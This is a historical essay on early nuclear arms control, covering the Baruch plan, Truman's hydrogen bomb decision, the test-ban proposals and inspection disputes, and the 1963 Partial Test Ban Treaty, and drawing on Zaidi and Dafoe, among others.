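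Neither government paused its programme during the talks. In November 1945, Bush and Groves had assumed in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development* that the United States would keep making at least the explosive material for bombs. A history from Y-12, a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, describes the plant as running at full speed throughout the negotiations, while the Soviet Union also continued its work. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why a plan to abolish the bomb allowed the Americans to keep producing it.

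Summerscales writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026) that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan but rejected Baruch's at once. Baruch did make the offer less attractive. But the earlier plan also put control of Soviet raw materials first and the surrender of American bombs last, so it is hard to see how it would have avoided the dispute over the order of these steps.

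### The vote of December 1946

Baruch pushed for a decision before the end of the year, and some of his allies disliked his methods. According to Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles*, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands complained privately that the Americans would not compromise, and at one point in December only Australia and Brazil backed his demand for an immediate showdown. The Australian delegation to the United Nations cabled home that, at the final meeting, Poland tried to delay and the United States pressed for a vote after lunch. Ten countries voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

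Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but it took place in the Atomic Energy Commission. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported for the *New York Herald Tribune* that the Commission had adopted its first report to the Council on 30 December. The count also rules out the Council, which had eleven members at the time, while the Commission had twelve because Canada also held a seat.

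The UN Atomic Energy Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After 82 meetings, by Time's count, the Commission had sent the Council a plan that would abolish the veto over punishments. The Council returned the problem to the Commission in March 1947. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, follows the talks through a second report that September and a third in May 1948, in which the negotiators admitted a stalemate. In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, but the Soviet Union voted against it and the resolution was not binding.

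### What Congress did in the same year

American lawmakers moved much faster at home. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, five days short of a year after Hiroshima. The act transferred the nuclear programme from the army to a new civilian agency, the US Atomic Energy Commission. Congress agreed to civilian control only after a bitter fight. The first bill, which the military supported, would have given the armed forces much more influence, and in February 1946 news of a Soviet spy ring nearly revived that approach.

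The Act shows that a legislature could respond to the bomb within a year when it did not need a rival's consent. It settled who controlled the American bomb but did not limit the weapons, and the civilian agency went on to build thousands of them. Whether the Act shortened the governance lag depends on whether governance only had to settle domestic control or also had to restrain the arms race.

The Act's secrecy rules also barred the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with its closest partners, even Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. In the Hyde Park note, Roosevelt had promised Churchill full collaboration after the war, but few people in Washington knew about the promise, and Truman disregarded it once he found out. Britain developed its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

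Zaidi and Dafoe think the domestic fight over civilian control also hurt the international effort. Atomic scientists, the main lobby for international control, spent much of 1946 campaigning for civilian control at home instead. Republicans who sided with the military on the domestic bill tended to side with it on the international question too.

### Whether any plan could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had several causes, and that removing one would probably not have changed the result. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe once most of the army had gone home. They also expected to win any arms race, so they saw little reason to take risks to prevent one. Baruch came to believe, in words Williams quotes, that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating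 mainly for propaganda.

After Hiroshima, Stalin committed fully to building a bomb. He did not want foreign inspectors in the country, and he seems not to have feared an arms race. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even desirable.

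A third obstacle would have remained even with more willing leaders. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb. Political scientists have since developed this trade-off into a general theory of why arms control is rare. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have been enough. They think success would have required a very different situation, such as equal military strength on both sides or Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945. Even a signed agreement might have broken down quickly.

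The opposing view is that the Americans and British wasted an earlier chance. Bohr believed that early consultation could have contributed decisively to trust between the allies. A month after Hiroshima, Stimson reached a similar position. He had once wanted to demand political reforms in return for atomic cooperation, but in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) he abandoned using the bomb as leverage and urged a direct approach to Moscow. He proposed a covenant under which the Soviet Union would not build the bomb, while the West would promise not to use it and would share the peaceful applications of atomic energy. Some cabinet members thought he wanted to give Stalin the bomb. Summerscales recounts that Oppenheimer, looking back in 1948, also faulted his government for working through United Nations forums instead of dealing directly with the Soviet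 leaders.

Much of the evidence that international control would have failed for any of several reasons concerns 1946, and it is weaker against an approach to the Soviet Union in 1944. Stalin had not yet made the bomb his highest priority, and the quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran had not yet damaged relations as they later did. He also knew from his spies that his allies were hiding the project from him, so they lost some of his trust and gained little by keeping it secret. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they are working from a single case, and that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

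Telling Stalin about the bomb in 1944 probably would not have produced an Atomic Development Authority. Bohr's scheme needed international access to every major Soviet plant, and nothing in Stalin's record suggests that he would have allowed it. He treated scientific exchange as a way to extract secrets. Early disclosure might have led to a friendlier negotiation, and perhaps to a modest agreement on something other than inspection.

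### The end of the American monopoly

American policy in these years depended on how long the monopoly would last, and General Groves, the official with the most influence on that question, was badly wrong. From November 1945 he usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed that December covered 97% of world output. Because the effort was secret, few people could challenge his reasoning. Bush, Conant and Szilard disagreed with him, but the project's secrecy rules had kept them from making their case widely. The public made the opposite mistake. By October 1947 about 60% of Americans in one survey believed that the Soviet Union was already producing bombs in quantity.

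Secrecy also kept American officials from knowing the size of their own arsenal. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had fewer than ten at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Officials were therefore negotiating over the American monopoly without knowing how many bombs the country had or how soon the monopoly would end.

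Some people wanted the United States to use force while it still had a nuclear monopoly. Several American generals favoured preventive war, and Bertrand Russell, who had called for new political thinking in 1945, urged the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war as part of a plan for world peace. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the government never used force. The public was tired of war, the military had few bombs and did not know where the Soviet plants were, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. Overconfidence may also have helped keep the peace, since officials who expected a long monopoly felt no urgency to strike.

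The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant had come closest to predicting the date, although the test came nearly five years after they wrote. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had expected the American lead to erode over five to twenty years, but the test came less than three and a half years after their report. It surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. By then the American stockpile had passed 100 warheads, more than eight times its size when Baruch gave his speech. Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September, and in November the United Nations suspended its talks on atomic control.

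## The hydrogen bomb and the proposals to stop short of it, 1949 to 1955

By the time the United Nations talks stopped, American officials were arguing in secret about a hydrogen bomb, called "the Super", that might be a thousand times stronger than the Hiroshima bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces the idea to a lunch in early 1942, when the physicists Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi discussed using a fission bomb to set off fusion. Bush and Conant worried about such a bomb in 1944 and hoped the prospect would persuade Roosevelt to consider international control. After the war the work almost stopped. By Teller's count, only three senior physicists worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949, for a combined eleven months.

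A small group therefore had more than seven years to think about how to govern the hydrogen bomb before the government decided to pursue it, but most of the serious argument took place in the last four months.

### The debate after the Soviet test

The Soviet fission test revived the project. On 5 October 1949, twelve days after Truman announced the test, Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners of the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an effort on the Super comparable to the Manhattan Project. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez travelled to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and then to Washington to make the same case. They reasoned that the Soviet Union would struggle to match American production of fission bombs, so it had every incentive to build a hydrogen bomb first. Teller wrote that if the Soviet Union succeeded, "our situation will be hopeless".

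They were guessing about the Soviet programme. John Manley, associate director of Los Alamos, admitted that his laboratory knew almost nothing about it. He concluded that the laboratory should stop assuming any Soviet timetable and work as fast as its resources allowed.

The commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and industrialists chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of them met in Washington on the last weekend of October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written that he could not conclude the country should leave the Super alone. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed a high-priority programme. It also recommended making more fissile material and developing fission bombs for the battlefield, so it was not proposing disarmament.

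The members split over what to do instead. Six, including Conant and Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment never to make the weapon. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that by giving it up the United States could set an example that limited the scale of war. They thought American fission bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built a Super and used it. Their annex did not predict that the Soviet Union would follow the American example, though Oppenheimer told Alvarez over lunch that weekend that it would.

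Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that the United States invite all nations to join a pledge not to develop or build such weapons. They argued that other countries could very probably detect a test even without inspectors.

The Fermi-Rabi pledge avoided the main difficulty of the 1946 plans, because nobody would have to enter Soviet territory to check compliance. The committee had explained that only a full test could show whether a given design worked, and a test would leave evidence detectable from far away. An American aircraft over the North Pacific had picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet fission test weeks earlier.

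Lee DuBridge, another committee member, questioned whether the Super was worth its cost. The area that an explosion destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy:

area ratio = (energy ratio)^(2/3).

A bomb with 1,000 times the energy would therefore destroy about 100 times the area. DuBridge thought thirty fission bombs would do as well as one Super against any realistic target. One Super would need the fissile material of four fission bombs. It would also need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, which would take up reactor time that could otherwise produce the material for another four. The total was equivalent to eight fission bombs' worth of material. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge estimated that the Super was only two or three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed.

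The same rule reduces the size of the second leap in capability. Mike, the first hydrogen bomb test, released 693 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, but by this rule it could destroy only about 78 times the area. That is 6.3 doublings in area, compared with 9.4 in energy, which is still an enormous increase in seven years.

Brien McMahon, the senator who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, used similar arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. He told Truman that if 143 fission bombs could devastate the same 1,000 square miles as one Super, there was no moral difference between them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not prevent this. They had given less thought to how they would use it. Their chairman, General Omar Bradley, told the advisory committee that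 the weapon's chief value was psychological.

The committee's position had weaknesses too. Galison and Bernstein point out that its members had endorsed slow work on the Super since 1947 and never explained why they now opposed it altogether. Acheson, then secretary of state, listened to Oppenheimer but was not persuaded. "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" he asked an associate. That was a good objection to the majority's proposal, but it did not apply to a mutual pledge.

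### Truman's decision

On 9 November the five commissioners split three to two against the weapon. The Atomic Energy Commission (1949) noted that it ordinarily took full responsibility for decisions about new weapons, after consulting the Defense Department, but that it could not make the final decision on this one. Truman then appointed a committee of Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, who had led the 1946 consultants and now chaired the commission.

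The committee of three met only twice. On 31 January 1950 its members agreed, Lilienthal reluctantly, to recommend going ahead, and went straight to Truman, who met with them for seven minutes. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They nodded, and he approved the project.

The decision came eighteen and a half weeks after Truman announced the Soviet test and just under seventeen weeks after Strauss proposed the programme. The advisory committee, the commission and the committee of three had sixteen members in total, counting Lilienthal once, since he sat on two. The Joint Chiefs, McMahon's committee and a few dozen scientists and officials also took part. Some of these people lacked basic facts. George Kennan, the head of policy planning at the State Department, never knew how many fission bombs his country had and never asked, according to a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books.

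Truman wanted to decide before a public debate began. A senator mentioned the Super on television on 1 November, but no newspaper followed it up for more than two weeks. Truman then barred officials and government scientists from discussing it publicly. A poll taken around the time of his announcement found 73% in favour of building the bomb and 18% against, but respondents were almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March, 68% wanted to try for international control before going ahead, though more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail.

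The Fermi-Rabi pledge was the first serious proposal for governing the hydrogen bomb. It came three years before the first test, so the proposal lag was about minus three years if an annex to an advisory report counts as an official plan. But there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop the idea, and the staff of the committee of three never studied it. Rabi later regretted that the advisers went home after their meeting and left the lobbying to the bomb's supporters.

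The failed plans of 1946 also made it harder for American officials to propose a simpler agreement. The United States had committed itself to inspection so thorough that the Soviet Union would not accept it. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any scheme less binding than the existing American proposal would cause too much dissent to win approval before Truman decided.

### A decision before a design

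Truman had approved work on a weapon that nobody knew how to make. The General Advisory Committee had given an "imaginative and concerted" effort a better than even chance of success within five years, but the design it had in mind turned out to be unworkable.

In that design, a fission bomb would heat part of a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to hundreds of millions of degrees. Fusion there was supposed to release enough energy to ignite the rest. But hot deuterium loses energy quickly as radiation, so it could cool before enough of its nuclei fused. Adding tritium lowered the ignition temperature, but making tritium used neutrons that could otherwise have made plutonium.

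During 1950, calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the burning would die out, and the estimated need for tritium kept rising. In November Gordon Dean, who had replaced Lilienthal as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that a single hydrogen bomb might use as much material as 100 or 150 fission bombs, whereas DuBridge had assumed eight. Teller told the advisory committee that better data might improve the outlook, but he had no new ideas.

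Early in 1951 Ulam brought Teller an idea, which Teller combined with his own work. In a secret report on 9 March, they proposed using the fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel to a very high density. X-rays from the fission explosion would carry the energy to the fuel before the blast destroyed the device. Nuclei in dense fuel collide more often, so fusion can release energy faster than the fuel loses it. Within four weeks Teller had a new type of bomb on paper. In June the leading weapons scientists met at Princeton and welcomed the approach.

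By then the government had been committed for over a year. On 10 March 1950 Truman had secretly ordered preparations for producing hydrogen bombs without waiting to learn whether they could work. He was reacting partly to the confession of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war and spied for the Soviet Union.

The uncertainty also affected the weapon's opponents. In February 1950, Hans Bethe, a leading nuclear physicist, refused to work on it. He agreed to consult after the Korean War began that summer, still hoping the weapon would prove impossible. Once Teller and Ulam had a workable design, he joined the effort, believing that the United States was now in a race. Oppenheimer later called the design "technically sweet" and said scientists tend to build such things first and argue about them afterwards. The best time to give up the weapon was before anyone knew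 how to build it, but at that stage its opponents could still hope that it was impossible and there would be nothing to give up.

### The panel that proposed not to test

In April 1952 the State Department convened a panel to think about long-term arms control with the Soviet Union. Its members were Oppenheimer, Bush, Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency, Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and John Dickey of Dartmouth College. McGeorge Bundy, a Harvard professor, became its executive secretary. The panel also took up the coming thermonuclear test, which Acheson had not expected.

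According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested on 6 May that the United States could promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. Without any inspection of Soviet territory, this would show whether the Soviet government kept its word. Bush offered this as an illustration rather than a firm proposal. Dulles suggested two other experiments. Each side might open one factory to a neutral inspection team, or the Americans might invite Soviet observers to an atomic test in return for an invitation to a Soviet one.

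John Ferguson, a State Department planner, objected to Bush's idea. American diplomats had insisted that disclosure and verification were essential to any disarmament agreement, and he thought a ban without inspectors would lead people to believe otherwise. The American plan then before the United Nations had five stages of disclosure and verification. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as head of policy planning, told the panel that none of it could take effect without some settlement in Korea. A test ban needed much less machinery, but it conflicted with the official position. Those at the meeting agreed that all three ideas deserved careful consideration.

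The panel took months to reach a view. A letter to Dulles on 3 July, sent with the June minutes of the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament (1952), described the panel's deliberations as "far from clear". The panel then proposed that the government call off the first test and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban all thermonuclear tests. Neither country could develop a reliable hydrogen bomb without testing it, the panel argued, and the United States would be safer if neither did. The ban had to come before the first test, because afterwards one side would already have the weapon the ban was meant to prevent.

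The proposed ban looked verifiable for the reasons Fermi and Rabi had given, but scientists on either side could have kept working on designs without detection, and their government could then have broken the ban whenever it was ready. The boundary between fission and fusion weapons was also blurred. An American test in May 1951 had already ignited a small amount of fusion fuel, and a treaty would have had to say whether such tests were allowed.

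A thermonuclear ban would also have let fission bombs grow to around half a megaton. Two weeks after Mike, the United States tested King, an all-fission bomb with about forty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. But the ban would have prevented the multi-megaton bombs responsible for most of the later growth in the stockpile's combined yield.

The proposal found no support in Washington. Acheson and the military leaders wanted the strategic and political power they expected from the weapon. In his memorandum *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Foster, then acting secretary of defense, had cited recent technical progress as a reason to re-evaluate the whole effort. Henry Smyth, a commissioner who had opposed the Super in 1949, was now considering how to exploit the test for psychological effect. Bush took his case as far as Acheson, who would not try to stop a project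 with so much technical and political momentum. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of a ban.

Bethe proposed a much smaller delay. On 9 September 1952 he wrote to Dean asking to postpone the test from 1 November, three days before the presidential election, until at least 5 November and preferably the 15th. He said that even a month's delay would make almost no difference to the programme. He feared that campaigning politicians would persuade Americans that they had become invincible and could risk a major war, and that incautious remarks would frighten Western Europeans. Wellerstein (2012), in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*, notes that Bethe did not mention the arms race, because he now considered the hydrogen bomb inevitable.

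Accounts differ on how Truman reacted to the idea of waiting until after the election. According to Galison and Bernstein, he tried to arrange a short delay, but the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers considered it too wasteful. According to the essay in The New York Review of Books, he rejected the suggestion because he thought it would let politics affect national security. Either way, the test went ahead on 1 November, and newspapers reported it six days later. Since the government did not postpone the test by even four days for an election, it seems very unlikely that it would have waited months for talks with Moscow.

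### Four tests in three years

The Mike test proved that the Teller-Ulam design, which used a fission bomb as its first stage and fusion fuel as its second, worked. American planners had expected the device to weigh about 80 tons and yield around five megatons, but its yield was about twice that. They also expected to need about another 18 months to put hydrogen bombs into the stockpile.

| Test | Date | Yield | Step in capability |
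|---|---|---|---|
| Mike (United States) | 1 November 1952 | 10.4 megatons | First two-stage explosion, too heavy for an aircraft |
| Soviet test | 12 August 1953 | About 0.4 megatons | Fusion fuel in a bomb small enough to carry |
| Bravo (United States) | 1 March 1954 | 15 megatons | Two-stage design small enough for an aircraft |
| Soviet test | 22 November 1955 | About 1.6 megatons | First Soviet two-stage explosion |

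Historians give different dates for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb because the 1953 device used fusion but had only one stage. Its designers placed layers of fusion fuel and uranium around a fission core. Ordinary explosives had to compress the whole assembly, which limited its size, and most of its energy came from fission. Galison and Bernstein call it a "mixed fission-fusion bomb" and date the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb to November 1955. The 1982 essay counts the 1953 explosion as the first Soviet thermonuclear test.

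The Soviet Union was nine months behind the United States if the earlier date is used, and three years behind if the later one is. In a 1954 statement, Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described the 1953 yield as well beyond the range of regular fission weapons. Yet the American King test had produced a slightly larger explosion nine months earlier using fission alone. The Soviet device was an important technical step, but it was no more powerful than a bomb the United States could have made without fusion.

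### Whether the United States could have waited

Strauss believed Truman had decided just in time, and that the Soviet Union would not have let the United States catch up if Truman had waited. Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, disagreed. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* he judged that the advisory committee had been basically right to oppose the programme. His book *The Advisors* compares the two countries' tests and considers a worst case in which the United States did nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test. York concluded that the United States would have had time to develop hydrogen bombs roughly in step with the Soviet Union, and that its much larger stock of fission bombs would have protected it in the meantime. Wellerstein also thinks the United States could have skipped the crash programme of 1950 and still come out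 well ahead.

The dates support York up to a point. In his worst case, the Americans would have had the 27 months between the Soviet tests of August 1953 and November 1955. They actually took 33 months from Truman's order to Mike, but Teller and Ulam did not have their design for the first 13. Mike came less than 20 months after their report, but Bravo, the first version an aircraft could carry, came almost 36 months after it. A late American programme that followed the same steps at the same pace could have matched the Soviet Union's first two-stage explosion but might have been most of a year late with a usable weapon.

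It would also have needed the key idea at the start. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the Teller-Ulam design came from a series of accidents and that nobody could have predicted when it would be found. Teller presented it as a natural result of earlier work, which more effort could have produced sooner. Each had a reason to favour his own version, since Bethe was defending the pace of the programme and Teller was complaining about it. If Bethe was right, stopping all research until 1953 would have been a bigger gamble than York's comparison suggests. Banning tests but allowing theoretical work would have been safer.

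York's estimate of the military danger seems sound, because the fission stockpile would have protected the United States during a delay of a year or so. The essay in The New York Review of Books calls York persuasive "technically, but not politically", because a president who had given up the weapon would have suffered severe political damage when the Soviet Union appeared to have built one.

Little evidence suggests that American restraint alone would have stopped the Soviet programme. Soviet scientists knew a hydrogen bomb might be possible from their own research, from Fuchs and from American public statements. Surviving accounts record no hesitation by Stalin and describe a rapid move to thermonuclear work after the Soviet atomic test of August 1949. The advisory committee's majority had thought it by no means certain that the Soviet Union would produce the weapon within a decade, but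 the Soviet Union did so in four to six years. York's argument does not depend on Soviet restraint, because in his worst case the Soviet programme proceeds as it actually did.

A mutual test ban might have had a better chance than an American example, but neither government ever raised an alternative with the other. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after Mike. If the United States had postponed the test until the new president, Dwight Eisenhower, had settled in, it could have offered a ban to Stalin's successors. They would have had to accept it quickly, though, because their scientists were only five months from a thermonuclear test.

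## The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and the treaties after it

Bush's panel proposed a test ban in 1952, but the proposal was secret, so officials could drop it without explaining why. In 1954 an American test went badly wrong, and stopping the tests became a popular cause around the world, but it took until 1963 to get a treaty.

### Fallout becomes a political problem

When a nuclear bomb explodes near the ground, it draws up soil or coral and coats it with radioactive material. The wind carries this fallout, which comes down over the following hours and days. The Bravo test of 1 March 1954, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, released far more energy than its designers had expected. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a military study from that May that found dangerous levels of fallout had covered about 5,000 square miles, roughly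 the area of Connecticut.

A Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, was fishing about 80 miles away, outside the area that the United States had closed to shipping. White ash fell on its 23 crewmen for hours. They reached port two weeks later with burns and radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September.

On 2 April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called in parliament for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. He wanted the nuclear powers to stop testing at once, even if an agreement on production and stockpiles had to wait. The plans of 1946 had dealt with every part of the problem together, from uranium mines to finished bombs, whereas Nehru singled out testing because it was the one activity already harming people in countries without bombs.

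President Eisenhower was tempted to accept a moratorium on testing. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May, and he thought accepting would put pressure on the Soviet government. Strauss, at the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing to preserve the American lead in weapons technology, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them. The commission publicly denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health, though its own studies had raised questions about strontium-90, a fallout product that gets into food. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

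Testing continued, and Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958.

### The experts' report and the moratorium

In March 1958 a panel under Hans Bethe, by then one of Eisenhower's science advisers, reported that the United States would be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year. A ban would therefore preserve an American advantage. The panel thought monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could detect violations other than small underground explosions. At the end of the month the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, which put Washington under pressure to respond.

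Eisenhower, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to let scientists study detection first. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer. It considered sampling the air for radioactive debris and recording sound waves, radio signals and seismic waves. The experts concluded that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Their report was vague about who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious event needed an inspection.

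On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did the same. He had told Strauss that the Atomic Energy Commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". Negotiations on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, after all three countries had rushed through some last tests.

The moratorium held for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors, but it did not slow warhead production. The American stockpile tripled between 1958 and 1961, from 7,345 warheads to 22,229.

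The negotiators came close to a treaty in the spring of 1960. They had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which a further moratorium would cover. Their leaders were to settle the length of that moratorium and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

By the summer of 1961, the American and Soviet governments were under military pressure to resume testing and were confronting each other over West Berlin. A panel of scientists told President Kennedy that the United States had no urgent need to test. A Soviet diplomat told an American official that his country was behind, having carried out only 70 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September and held its third test within days. Kennedy ordered underground tests in reply and said of the Soviet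 government, "They had spit in our eye three times." On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, and the United States returned to atmospheric testing the following April. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as all three nuclear powers had tested in the atmosphere in the six years before the moratorium.

### Three inspections or seven

The dispute over inspections was about underground tests. Airborne debris had revealed the Soviet test of 1949, but an underground test may be detectable from abroad only by its seismic signal, and earthquakes also produce seismic signals.

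An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground first moves away from the source in some directions and towards it in others. A distant seismometer can show the difference if the signal is strong. If it is weak, background vibration hides the first movement, and the record shows only that something shook the ground. Somebody would then have to visit the site and look for signs of digging or radioactivity.

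In January 1959 American negotiators announced that underground tests would be harder to detect than the experts had thought. Data from a recent series of underground tests suggested that far more earthquakes would look like explosions. The Soviet delegation refused to discuss the new figures and disputed them, correctly as it turned out. The US Air Force office responsible for detection had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, and its work was so secret that the error took several years to come to light. Edward Teller also argued that a country could muffle an underground explosion so that it sent out a much weaker seismic signal.

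American officials worked out their demand as a sampling problem. In 1960 they proposed to inspect 20% of the unidentified events above a certain size on Soviet territory, or about 20 a year, which implies about 100 such events. If inspectors chose sites at random, the chance of visiting at least one secret test would be

chance = 1 − (1 − inspections ÷ unidentified events)^(number of secret tests).

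With 100 unidentified events, 20 inspections would have given a 20% chance of visiting the site of a single secret test and a 67% chance of visiting at least one of five. The chances would have been 7% and 30% with seven inspections, and 3% and 14% with three. Real inspectors would have done better than chance, because they could have used intelligence to choose sites. Better seismology would have helped as much as more visits. If it had cut the unidentified events to 50, seven inspections would have had a 53% chance of reaching at least one of five secret tests. By 1962 an American research programme called Vela had found that the Soviet Union did have fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests, and Washington lowered its demands.

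| Date | Inspections a year the United States and Britain wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The figure of seven inspections comes from a chronology in Time. Kennedy was privately willing to go down to five. Khrushchev thought he had already made the decisive concession. He claimed that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him. In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection.

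Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, thought the United States ran a greater risk without a test ban than with one. But a treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where conservatives wanted verification without gaps, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff could probably have defeated it by testifying against it.

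Khrushchev said, with some justification, that the inspectors would be spies. At a White House meeting in January 1959, Eisenhower and his advisers had discussed how important it was to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev gave another reason in his memoirs, writing that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". If that was his main concern, the difference between three visits and seven mattered less than it appeared, because even a few visits could have exposed Soviet weakness. The two sides had also not agreed on how an inspection would work, so compromising on five visits would not by itself have produced a treaty.

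### Ten days in Moscow

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the two countries close to war, made both leaders keener on an agreement. They exchanged secret letters through the spring. On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. Early in July he signalled that he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests.

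The American diplomat Averell Harriman, the British minister Lord Hailsham and the Soviet government began talks on 15 July. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, the negotiators initialled a text on 25 July. The foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each country could watch for violations with its own instruments, so nobody needed to send inspectors.

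The talks were short because they no longer included the hardest issue. Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, Kennedy and Macmillan had offered one in September 1961, and the Americans and British had presented a full draft in August 1962 covering the same three environments as the 1963 treaty. Khrushchev had rejected all of them. The outline of the treaty had therefore been available for more than four years, and it relied on detection methods that existed before Eisenhower's offer.

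Khrushchev left no clear explanation of why he changed his mind. Both countries had just finished very large series of tests, so they had less to lose by stopping. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which was about to test its first bomb and was quarrelling bitterly with Moscow. The Soviet government also worried about West Germany getting nuclear weapons. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. During the talks Harriman hinted at joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev did not respond.

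Fallout explains the form of the treaty better than its timing. Public anger over fallout had been strong since 1954, and the governments ignored it for years at a time. Once they gave up on a complete ban, they settled for banning the tests that spread radioactivity across borders. Years of public pressure for a ban also helped in the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on continued underground testing and better means of monitoring Soviet compliance. The United States also kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready to resume atmospheric tests at short notice. That programme lasted until 1993 and cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion.

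### What the treaty changed

The treaty succeeded in moving the tests underground. The usual totals show how completely its three original parties complied, and how much testing continued.

| Nuclear tests | Before the treaty | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere, space and under water: United States, Soviet Union and Britain | 455 | 0 |
| Atmosphere: France and China | 4 | 69 |
| Underground: all countries | About 100 | About 1,400 |

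France and China refused to sign. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and had carried out 23 atmospheric tests by 1980. France carried out 50, the first four in the Algerian desert in 1960 and 1961, although Burr and Montford place all 50 in the South Pacific after the treaty.

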